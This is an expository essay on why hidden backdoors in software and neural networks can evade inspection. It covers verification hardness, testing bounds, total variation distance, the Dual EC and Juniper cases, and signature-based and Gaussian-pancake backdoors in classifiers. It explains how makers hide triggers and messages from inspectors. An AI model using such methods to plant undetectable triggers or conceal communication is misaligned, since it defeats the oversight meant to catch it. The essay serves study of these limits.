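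Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. An inspector may want to know whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Such an input is a certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists results on the difficulty of such questions, starting with a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

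To see why, we can turn 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check this clause by computing max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

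The inputs could also be fractions, so each variable x gets two more units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1). The first minus the second is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these differences, and we require it to be zero. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so an efficient checker for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

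Großmann also cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, and stronger results for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each position copies information from the single best-matching position instead of taking a weighted average over many, as a standard transformer does. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. In the worst case, both problems therefore require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This lower bound is proven without any hardness assumption.

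The proof depends on inputs of unlimited length. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a small transformer can check an enormous counter, and they construct transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, too many for anyone to use as a trigger. If the model accepts at most a million symbols, any accepted input is short enough to write down and test, and deciding whether one exists is back in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify.

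### The claims of *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a more sweeping argument, presenting five "pillars of impossibility" for safe AI. One is a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and defines a policy that acts safely on an m-bit input if the formula is true for that input, and unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

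This is correct for perfect safety, and Yao extends it to policies that fail on a fraction of inputs below 2⁻ᵐ. But there are only 2ᵐ inputs, so a policy within that limit cannot fail on even one. The theorem covers a tolerance of one failure in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million of those. It therefore doesn't support Yao's claim that this tolerance falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

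Random tests don't help when an attacker chooses the input, as with the payment program, which misbehaves for one reference number in 2⁶⁴. Yao similarly defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which it can do harm. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but it doesn't show that the system under inspection is one of the hard ones to verify, which is a worst case over systems rather than inputs.

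Another of Yao's pillars is that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero (roughly, no volume) among all possible weight settings. This looks wrong. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If so, a network whose margin is strictly larger than required stays safe under every sufficiently small change to its weights, so the safe networks around it fill some volume. Yao's own experiment with a looser safety standard also found that 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met that standard.

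### What current verifiers can do

Verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs at once instead of trying every input. Suppose we want to prove that max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) never exceeds 0.6 for x between 0 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a crude upper bound on the difference is 1, which is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the range at x = ½ replaces billions of inputs with two cases. The expression equals x in the lower half and 1 − x in the upper half, so it never exceeds ½. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit, but good bounds usually make most of the splits unnecessary.

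Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how well this works. Each tool ran on a single rented cloud machine, and the time limits for each set of problems added up to at most six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of about 2,700 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. The table gives its results on some problem sets from both tracks.

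| Networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
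| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of verification difficulty. The vision transformers were much harder to verify than the sentence classifiers, even with a limit of 100 seconds per problem instead of 20. This was partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer problems, had removed the easy cases. Even these transformers are tiny compared with a language model, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach for verifiers.

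For someone looking for a backdoor, what the tools prove matters more than how often they succeed. Most of the image problems ask whether small changes to one particular picture can change its label. A proof that they can't doesn't rule out a trigger that looks quite different from that picture. One set of 12 problems, on safety certificates for control systems, covers every state in a bounded space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, but those systems have only two to six inputs.

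Verifiers also make mistakes. SoundnessBench consists of networks in which the designers hid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in each of the 50 cases, though some of its developers had also helped to design the test. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA wrongly declared 12 and 18 of the same cases safe, respectively. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require a checkable proof whenever a tool declares a network safe.

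*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes a separate competition for tools that verify ordinary programs. In the results SV-COMP (2026) published, CPAchecker came first at deciding whether a C program can reach a forbidden point, and Symbiotic came first on memory errors.

One question of the first kind is whether any request to the payment program can reach the line that approves a payment over the limit. A tool that reasons about the code can solve for the reference number in one step in the plain version, but in the hashed version it can find the number only by inverting the hash.

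### Why NP-hardness hides nothing by itself

A proof that checking networks is NP-complete is evidence only of worst-case hardness, so it does not show that a maker can hide things in them. Different efficient algorithms may fail on different instances, and the theorem gives no way to produce those instances. A maker who wants to hide a backdoor must be able to produce hard instances on demand. The maker must also know the answers, since otherwise nobody could trigger the backdoor.

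Suppose the maker guards the exception in the payment program with a large 3-SAT formula, so that the program approves any amount if the bits of a (now much longer) reference number satisfy the formula. If the maker draws the clauses at random, the formula may well be hard to solve, but then the maker doesn't know a solution either.

The obvious remedy, choosing the secret solution first and keeping only the random clauses that it satisfies, leaks the secret. A clause on three given variables can take eight forms, depending on which variables have a "not" in front of them, and the secret satisfies seven of the eight. Each variable matches its secret value in four of those seven forms and contradicts it in three. With enough clauses, an inspector can therefore recover the whole solution by counting how often each variable appears with and without a "not". There are subtler ways to plant a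 solution, but NP-completeness doesn't guarantee that any of them works.

The verification competition included a similar test. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks. He knew in advance which formulas had solutions. Three of the tools solved all 100, so although 3-SAT is NP-complete, these instances weren't hard enough to hide their answers from those tools.

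In the hashed version, the maker picks the secret before hashing it, and so has both a hard problem and its answer. This relies on the existence of one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. No one has proved from the weaker assumption alone that it is possible to generate hard problems together with their answers.

Yao also uses cryptography to argue that a hidden trap can survive any attempt to make a policy safe. Yao ties the trap to the secret key of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The argument depends on the security of that function, not on coNP-completeness.

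## Information-theoretic hiding: too few tests, or no trace to find

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the trigger in the hashed version of the payment program by hashing every possible reference number. Other kinds of hiding work even against unlimited computing power. An inspector who may only run the program a limited number of times will almost certainly never hit the trigger. An inspector who reads every bit of an artifact learns nothing about whether its maker was honest if an honest maker would have been just as likely to deliver the same bits.

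### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Suppose an inspector runs m tests, each with probability ε of hitting the trigger. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the tests find the trigger with probability at most mε. In the payment program, ε is 1 in 2⁶⁴, which gives the one-in-18-billion chance for a billion tests.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Until a test hits the trigger, the program answers exactly as a clean one would, so the inspector learns only that the numbers tried so far are not the secret. The inspector could just as well have written the whole list of tests in advance. More computing power doesn't help either, because the answers contain no other information about the secret.

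The chance that m independent random tests all miss is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε), so ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to keep the failure rate at or below η. Srivastava states this number as a requirement, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The difference is negligible for rare triggers. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, the formula gives 2,996 tests for 95% confidence, and the true minimum is 2,995.

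For the payment program, 95% confidence takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ random tests, or 1,750 years at a billion a second. Testing the numbers in order, without repeats, cuts this to about 555 years. Both figures assume that testing the trigger always reveals it. If the trigger worked only one time in ten, a random test would expose it with probability ε/10, and the inspector would need ten times as many random tests.

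The value of ε depends on which tests the inspector runs. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. An inspector who thinks of snow can test the car in it, which raises ε from nearly zero to nearly one. But an inspector has no similar way to guess a random 64-bit number. The limit is therefore severe when the maker chose the trigger without any pattern, but much less so when a thoughtful tester might imagine the trigger.

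### What missed triggers do to a risk estimate

Testers often want to know how much harm a system will do in use, not just whether it has a trigger. Srivastava studies how accurately black-box tests can estimate that harm. Let ε be the highest rate at which a trigger appears in testing, and δ the lowest rate at which it appears in use. Loss runs from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average loss between triggered and ordinary inputs.

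A *passive* evaluator draws m random test inputs and watches the outputs. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk in use has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe. When mε is at most 1/6, that error is at least 5δL/24.

With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test hits the trigger, and the results then look the same for both models. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so any single estimate must be off by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's published bound of δL/4 is therefore conservative by a factor of two.

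In the payment example, suppose a fraudster who knows the secret will make every payment, and each improper approval counts as a loss of 1. Then δ and L are both 1. Even after a billion clean tests, any estimate of the risk will be off by an average of nearly 0.5 or more for at least one of the two programs, clean or tampered. An inspector who ran no tests and guessed 0.5 would do about as well in the worst case.

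For an *adaptive* evaluator, who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, the bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. Srivastava's proof places the trigger inputs at random so that every new query has probability ε of hitting one, however the evaluator chose it.

This bound contains ε where the passive one contains δ, so it is very weak for rare triggers. For the payment program it is about 10⁻²⁰. The weakness is real, not a defect of the proof, because ordinary customers hit a randomly placed trigger no more often than testers do. The trigger therefore does almost no harm until somebody who knows it supplies the inputs.

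Srivastava considers this privileged knowledge a matter for cryptography. In the theorem that uses a one-way function with a secret key, whoever holds the key can make every input in use a trigger (δ = 1), while efficient testers without the key cannot detect the backdoor. But the hardness assumption seems unnecessary for black-box testing. The maker of the payment program can tell an accomplice the secret number. The accomplice can then trigger the backdoor every time, while a tester with unlimited computing power and m queries finds it with probability at most m/2⁶⁴.

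Both bounds concern models that Srivastava constructed to behave perfectly normally on every input that isn't a trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models are like this. If a backdoored model also behaves slightly oddly on ordinary inputs, testers can measure that difference.

### Reading instead of testing

This limit can disappear as soon as the inspector opens the file, as it does for the plain version of the payment program.

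Srivastava's cryptographic construction also fails to hide its triggers from an inspector who can read the code. Each input has two halves, x and π, and is a trigger if a function f turns π into x. The inspector can pick any π, set x = f(π), and so produce a working trigger without inverting anything. The theorem therefore has to assume that the evaluator can't compute f. The hashed payment program is harder to defeat this way because its target value is fixed, and a reader has to work backwards from it.

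For neural networks, Srivastava calculates how much it would help to have a *probe*, a detector that reads a network's internal signals and guesses whether a trigger is active. Let γ be the share of triggered inputs the probe flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with failure rate η, 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) inputs from real use and the same number from testing are enough. This number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggered and ordinary inputs, an error of 0.05 and a failure rate of 5%, it is about 62,000 inputs from each source.

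That result is weaker than it seems, because the calculation assumes that the inspector has inputs from real use, with triggers among them at their real frequency, and knows how accurate the probe is on this particular backdoor. An inspector who had those inputs and could score the network's answers wouldn't need a probe, because averaging the loss over 738 inputs would give the same accuracy. But when the trigger is secret, nobody except the maker has an example of it until someone uses it.

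So white-box access is worth exactly as much as the artifact gives away, which may be everything or nothing.

### The best possible test

*Total variation distance* (TV) measures how well the best test can distinguish the artifacts of an honest process from those of a tampering process. It is the largest difference any yes-or-no test can achieve between how often it answers "yes" on honest artifacts and how often it does so on tampered ones. For a finite list of possible artifacts, TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences between each artifact's probabilities under the two processes. It is 0 if the two processes have the same distribution, and 1 if they never produce the same artifact.

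For example, suppose an honest maker picks a configuration number at random from 1 to 100. A tampering maker's backdoor works with only 90 of these numbers, so the tampering maker picks at random from those 90. Each of the ten unusable numbers has probability 0.01 in the honest process and 0 in the tampering process. Each of the other 90 has probability 0.01 in the honest process and about 0.0111 in the tampering process. The absolute differences add up to 0.2, and TV is half of that, 0.1.

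The best test returns "honest" on the ten unusable numbers and "tampered" on the rest. If a fair coin decided which process made the artifact, this test would be right 10% of the time when the maker was honest and always when the maker tampered. That is 55% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

The general formula follows in the same way. For each possible artifact, the best rule is to name the process more likely to have produced it. The chance of seeing that artifact and naming the wrong process is half the smaller of the two processes' probabilities of producing it. Over all artifacts, these smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, so the error rate is (1 − TV)/2 and the best success rate is (1 + TV)/2. If TV is one in a million, the best success rate is 50.00005%. No new scanner, interpretability method or AI reviewer can beat this, because each is a test and the definition already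 covers every test.

The fair coin also makes inspection look more useful than it would be if tampering were rare. Suppose that only one supplier in a thousand tampers. An artifact with one of the 90 usable numbers is about 1.11 times as likely to come from a tamperer as from an honest maker, so the probability of tampering rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 900, an increase that would lead few customers to cancel an order.

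### Evidence from many artifacts

An inspector who receives many artifacts from the same maker can do better, but TV alone doesn't determine how much better. Srivastava shows that if the maker produces n artifacts independently, the distance between the two possible collections is at most 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ, which is never more than n × TV. If TV is one in a million, the best success rate with a thousand artifacts is at most 50.05%.

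That is only an upper bound. The number of artifacts an inspector needs depends on the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible artifacts, where p and q are an artifact's probabilities under the two processes. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the number needed for an error rate below one in ten is about 1 divided by this distance, up to a constant factor. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) shows that the squared Hellinger distance lies between TV² and 2 × TV, where TV is the total variation distance. With a TV of 0.1, an inspector could therefore need on the order of ten artifacts or on the order of a hundred.

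Both cases occur. In the configuration example, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.10. An honest maker has a 90% chance of using at least one of the ten telltale numbers within 22 deliveries, while a tamperer never uses them, so an inspector who sees none in 22 deliveries has good grounds for suspicion. Suppose instead that honest makers set a certain bit to 1 half the time and tampering makers set it to 1 in 60% of deliveries. TV is again 0.1, but the squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.01, and the inspector needs roughly 160 deliveries to be right 90% of the time. The first example takes fewer deliveries because a single telltale number rules out tampering, whereas a small shift in frequencies can be detected only over many deliveries.

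These calculations assume that the maker tampers with every delivery or with none. If the maker tampers with one delivery in a thousand, chosen at random, the TV per delivery falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, and 200 deliveries can't raise the inspector's success rate above 51%. The inspector also has to know what honest deliveries look like, which may be hard to learn if the suspect is the only supplier.

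If TV is exactly zero, an inspector can't tell the two distributions apart, however many independent artifacts they examine. If TV is small but positive, examining enough artifacts could reveal the difference, at least in theory. The backdoored networks of Bogdanov and colleagues fall into this second case, because their distribution is close to the honest one but not identical.

### A message that leaves no trace

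The *one-time pad*, a method of encryption, achieves a distance of exactly zero. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips the bits of the message wherever the key has a 1. The receiver flips the same bits again to recover the message.

With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the result is 1101. The key 1001 also turns the message 0100 into 1101. For every message, exactly one key produces 1101. Since all 16 keys are equally likely, every message produces 1101 with probability 1/16, and the same holds for every other result. An inspector who tries all 16 keys gets all 16 possible messages, with no reason to prefer any of them.

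A maker can use this to hide a message in an artifact. Suppose the honest build process gives each copy of the payment program a random 128-bit serial number. A dishonest maker encrypts a 128-bit message to an accomplice with a one-time pad and uses the result as the serial number. Every serial number is as likely as in the honest process, so TV is 0. Even with unlimited time to read the whole program, an inspector can do no better than a coin toss at telling whether the serial number holds a message.

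More evidence can still break the scheme. If the maker uses the same key for two messages, the inspector can compare the two serial numbers bit by bit and mark where they differ. This cancels out the key and shows where the two messages differ. If both messages are in ordinary English, the pattern of differences will not look random. The key would also reveal a hidden message, but it isn't in the program.

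### A property of the artifact, or something the maker knows

If honest and tampered artifacts have the same distribution, any property that depends only on the artifact is equally common in both. So if "contains a backdoor" is defined as such a property and every tampered artifact has it, then every honest one does too. If the distance between the distributions is small but not zero, nearly all honest artifacts have any property that all the tampered ones have. With a TV of 0.1, at least 90% of them do.

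The difference between a dishonest maker and an honest one must therefore lie outside the artifact, and in the cases that matter it is something the maker knows. A dishonest maker who holds the one-time pad can read the serial number as a message. An honest maker's serial number could also be read as a message, given a suitable key, but nobody has that key or a reason to want it.

Cryptographers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define a secure hash function. Finding a *collision*, two different inputs with the same hash, should be infeasible. But a hash function turns inputs of any length into outputs of one fixed length, so there are more inputs than outputs and collisions must exist. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that there is therefore a short, fast program that prints a collision, because the two inputs can be written into it. People may be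 unable to write that program because nobody knows which two inputs to put in. So the statement "no efficient program finds a collision" is false for every particular hash function, even a good one.

The traditional way around this is to treat the function as a random pick from a large family, so that nobody can have prepared a collision before the pick. Rogaway finds this unsatisfying for functions such as SHA-1, a widely used standard, because its designers never indicated that they had picked it at random. The alternative is to state security theorems as explicit recipes that anyone who knows how to break a certain signature scheme can use to find a collision. Such a theorem doesn't need a mathematical definition of what humanity knows, because it only shows how to get from knowledge of one attack to knowledge of another.

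A backdoor key may exist for every artifact of a given kind, so the useful question for an inspector is whether anybody has the key. The artifact may contain no information about that.

### The constants in Dual EC

This happened with a published standard. Computers need random numbers to create secret keys, and they usually use a *pseudorandom number generator* to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four such generators. One of them, Dual EC, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

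Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. Computers can do this quickly even for 256-bit numbers. The *discrete logarithm problem* is to take two points and find which multiple of one gives the other, and there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to solve it for numbers this large.

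The standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. In each round it does two things:

1. It computes sP and takes the x-coordinate as the new state.
2. It multiplies Q by the new state, drops the first 16 bits of the x-coordinate, and outputs the remaining 240.

There is always a number d for which P = dQ. A clock with seven hours shows why. Starting from 3 and adding 3 repeatedly gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 0, so every hour is a multiple of 3. For example, 5 is four times 3. The number of points on the curve is prime, as seven is, so the multiples of Q also run through every point, including P. Finding the multiple is easy on the clock, but on the curve it means computing a discrete logarithm.

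In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, showed in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* how someone who knows d could predict the generator's output. The attacker takes one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of these correspond to a point on the curve, and one of those points is tQ, where t is the generator's current state. The attacker doesn't know t, but can multiply each candidate point by d. For the correct point, d × tQ = t × dQ = tP, which is the point from which the generator will take its next state. The attacker eliminates the wrong candidates by comparing their predictions with a little more output, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

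Shumow and Ferguson didn't know the secret number d for the official points, so to test this they chose their own d, computed a new Q from it and put that Q into the generator. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. In their slides, they state that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and that they couldn't tell whether the designer knew d.

Nobody could have told from the constants P and Q alone whether the designer had a key. As *Dual EC DRBG* describes, a designer who wants the key picks a random number e, sets Q = eP, and quickly calculates d from e. A designer who doesn't want a key can pick Q at random from the points on the curve. Each value of e gives a different point, and together they give every possible Q, so both procedures produce each Q with the same probability. The total variation distance between the two distributions is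 therefore exactly zero, and this step needs no hardness assumption.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the emails. That private key is what an attacker needs, so an honest designer and a dishonest one could have run the same program and published the same Q, differing only in whether the private key was deleted afterwards.

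The claim that outsiders can't use the back door rests on a hardness assumption, because anyone able to solve the discrete logarithm problem could compute d from the published points. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, call Dual EC secure, as far as is publicly known, against an attacker who knows P and Q but not d. If that changed, everybody could exploit the generator, and the inspector could compute d. The inspector would still not know whether the NSA had d in 2006, because d exists for every choice of points and computing it now doesn't show that the NSA knew it then.

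### Where the evidence about Dual EC came from

All the evidence about what the designer knew came from outside the two points. Johnson's email added that Q could have been generated the same way as the curve's standard starting point, which would have made it much harder for the designer to know d. The NSA had rejected this, and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA explained that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

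The standard described how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and only products with the official points could get the certification. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. Bernstein and colleagues say they know of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule.

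When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicised the problem in 2007, NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. The constants couldn't reveal whether anyone had those numbers, so NIST was in effect asking critics for proof that no examination of the standard could provide.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, after NIST had withdrawn its recommendation of Dual EC, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of the company's products. These reports are strong evidence about what the designer knew, and they came from leaks and journalism rather than cryptanalysis.

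Inspectors did find faults in the design. Kristian Gjøsteen showed in March 2006 that the output was measurably biased, and two other researchers soon improved the attack. But the bias arises because the generator outputs too many bits per round, so it would be there whether or not anyone had kept d. The back door is also there either way, and anyone who reads the algorithm carefully can see that d exists and what it would do. Bernstein and colleagues sensibly conclude that an honest designer would not have kept the key, but that a generator shouldn't have one in the first place. A customer can reject Dual EC for that reason without settling what the NSA knew. Customers can't apply the same policy to hash functions, because all hash functions have collisions.

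A later case shows that inspectors can learn little from the constants even when they have two sets to compare. In 2008 the network equipment company Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its secure routers, using its own Q. In 2012 an intruder changed the source code. Judging by Juniper's later repairs, the intruder did little more than replace Q and update the built-in self-test to expect the new output. Whoever knew the new d could then decrypt customers' traffic. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic.

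The official releases contained the intruder's point for about three years. To anyone without the key, the altered routers' output looked as random as before, so no test of the output would have revealed the change. Hiding the change in the output was cryptographic, because it relied on testers being unable to compute discrete logarithms. Juniper found the change in December 2015 by reviewing its own code.

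Comparing the old and new versions proves that somebody replaced the constant, but not that the original was any safer. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, but the company has never explained how it generated that point, and Checkoway and colleagues say they cannot know whether anyone held the matching d. After press coverage of their findings, Juniper committed to removing Dual EC altogether.

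## Cryptographic hiding: backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Few dishonest makers can match the honest process as closely as the designer of Dual EC could. Most tampering leaves some trace that an inspector with unlimited time would find. But if nobody can find the trace in a reasonable time, the maker is almost as safe as if there were no trace. Cryptographers define this case precisely.

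### Restricting the inspector to efficient tests

Suppose a test labels each artifact "honest" or "tampered". Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it answers "tampered" on tampered artifacts and on honest ones. Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can achieve. The *security parameter* n is a number, such as the key length, that the maker can increase to strengthen the hiding. Two processes are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a *negligible* advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows.

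Limiting the inspector to efficient tests can make two very different distributions indistinguishable. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator stretches a 256-bit seed into 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An inspector with unlimited time could try every seed, and would mistake a truly random string for the generator's output with probability at most 2⁻⁷⁴⁴. The total variation distance between the generator's output and truly random strings is therefore almost 1, the maximum. But if the generator is secure, no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing.

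An efficient inspector can't make up for this by collecting more artifacts. A batch of k honest deliveries can be turned into k tampered ones by swapping one delivery at a time. If a test has some advantage in telling the two batches apart, at least one of the k swaps accounts for at least 1/k of it. Anyone who knows both the honest and the tampering procedures can generate the rest of the batch, and so can use the test on a single delivery with at least 1/k of the advantage. So if every efficient test has a negligible advantage on one delivery, every efficient test also has a negligible advantage on any number of deliveries that an efficient inspector could examine.

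### What makes a backdoor undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues build their definition from three procedures:

1. Honest training takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes.
2. Tampered training takes the same examples and returns a classifier and a backdoor key.
3. Activation takes an input and the key, and returns a nearby input that the tampered classifier puts in the opposite class.

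A backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from honest and tampered training are computationally indistinguishable, whatever the training data. It is *white-box undetectable* if this holds for inspectors with white-box access, and *black-box undetectable* if it holds for inspectors with black-box access.

In the loan classifier example, activating the backdoor might mean changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The bank can efficiently test the classifier's accuracy on past applications. An undetectable backdoor therefore can't make the classifier noticeably less accurate, and inputs that trigger it must be very rare among ordinary applications.

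### A backdoor for any model

A *digital signature* shows that a message comes from a particular person. The signer computes it from the message using a secret signing key, and anyone can check it using the matching public key. In a secure scheme, an efficient attacker without the signing key has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of their choice. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

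On that assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The tampered model consists of the original model and a signature check, which treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the tampered model gives whatever answer the input specifies; otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The two models can differ only on validly signed inputs, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature.

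A *signed version* of the payment program would work the same way. It would approve any payment whose reference number, now much longer, is the maker's signature on the payer, payee and amount.

An inspector who reads the model will see a signature check that nobody requested, and can reject the model for that reason alone. As in the hashed version of the payment program, reading doesn't reveal a trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a four-layer network can check the signatures of one particular scheme. Such a network would look more natural than a separate block of code, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to a reader.

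A backdoor can be black-box undetectable without signatures. In a simpler construction from the same paper, the model computes an n-bit checksum of each input and compares it with a secret pattern. As with the plain version of the payment program, black-box testers can't detect the backdoor whatever their computing power, but anyone who reads the model can use it. Signatures protect the maker against people who have read the model or seen the backdoor in use.

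### Triggers that nobody can copy

In the hashed version of the payment program, the first fraudulent payment puts the secret reference number in the bank's records. Any clerk who notices the number can then approve any payment. In the signed version, the records show only a signature for one payer, payee and amount, which is useless for any other payment.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Many classifiers without backdoors have *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that make the classifier give a different answer, so the definition can't require that outsiders never find one. It compares an attacker who has the model and can request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like with an attacker who has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker who can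 make requests, some efficient attacker who can't is almost as likely to find a new adversarial example.

The signature backdoor meets this definition. An attacker who can't request triggered inputs can create a new pair of keys, put the new public key in a copy of the model, and sign as many inputs for that copy as they want. If they use these triggered inputs to find a new adversarial example that doesn't contain a forged signature, that example must exploit a weakness of the original classifier, so it also works on the real model.

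### Hiding in the random weights

To hide a backdoor from a customer who will read the model, its maker needs weights that look like an honest maker's. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for *random Fourier feature* networks, which have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a random shift and one random weight per input coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution. The unit multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the results and the shift to get a number t, and outputs cos(2πt). Training doesn't change these units and only sets how much each one counts in a final sum, whose sign decides the class.

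The function cos(2πt) repeats when t grows by 1 and changes sign when t grows by ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. For example, it is about 0.81 at t = 0.1 and −0.81 at t = 3.6. The backdoor key is a list of numbers that, when added to the input, changes every unit's t by almost exactly one of these sign-changing amounts. This reverses the sign of every unit's output, so the final sum also changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The maker chooses the key first and then generates random weights that give it this effect.

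We can picture each unit's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per input coordinate. Untampered weights form a round, fuzzy cloud. Tampered weights look the same from almost every angle, but along the key's direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a pattern cryptographers call *Gaussian pancakes*. In 100 dimensions, the layers can be a twentieth of a standard deviation apart. Along a line only three degrees from the key's direction, they would blur into an ordinary bell curve, with ripples of less than one part in a billion.

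### Continuous Learning With Errors

Finding the layers is closely related to *Learning With Errors* (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. The task is to find a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would solve the equations.

*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLWE, a version that uses real numbers instead of whole ones. Each sample consists of a random point from a round cloud and a number z between 0 and 1. To compute z, we measure how far the point lies along a secret direction, multiply by a fixed number γ, add a little random noise, and keep only the part after the decimal point. The problem is to distinguish these samples from samples in which z is chosen at random. The points for which z is close to ½ form the pancakes that the backdoor needs.

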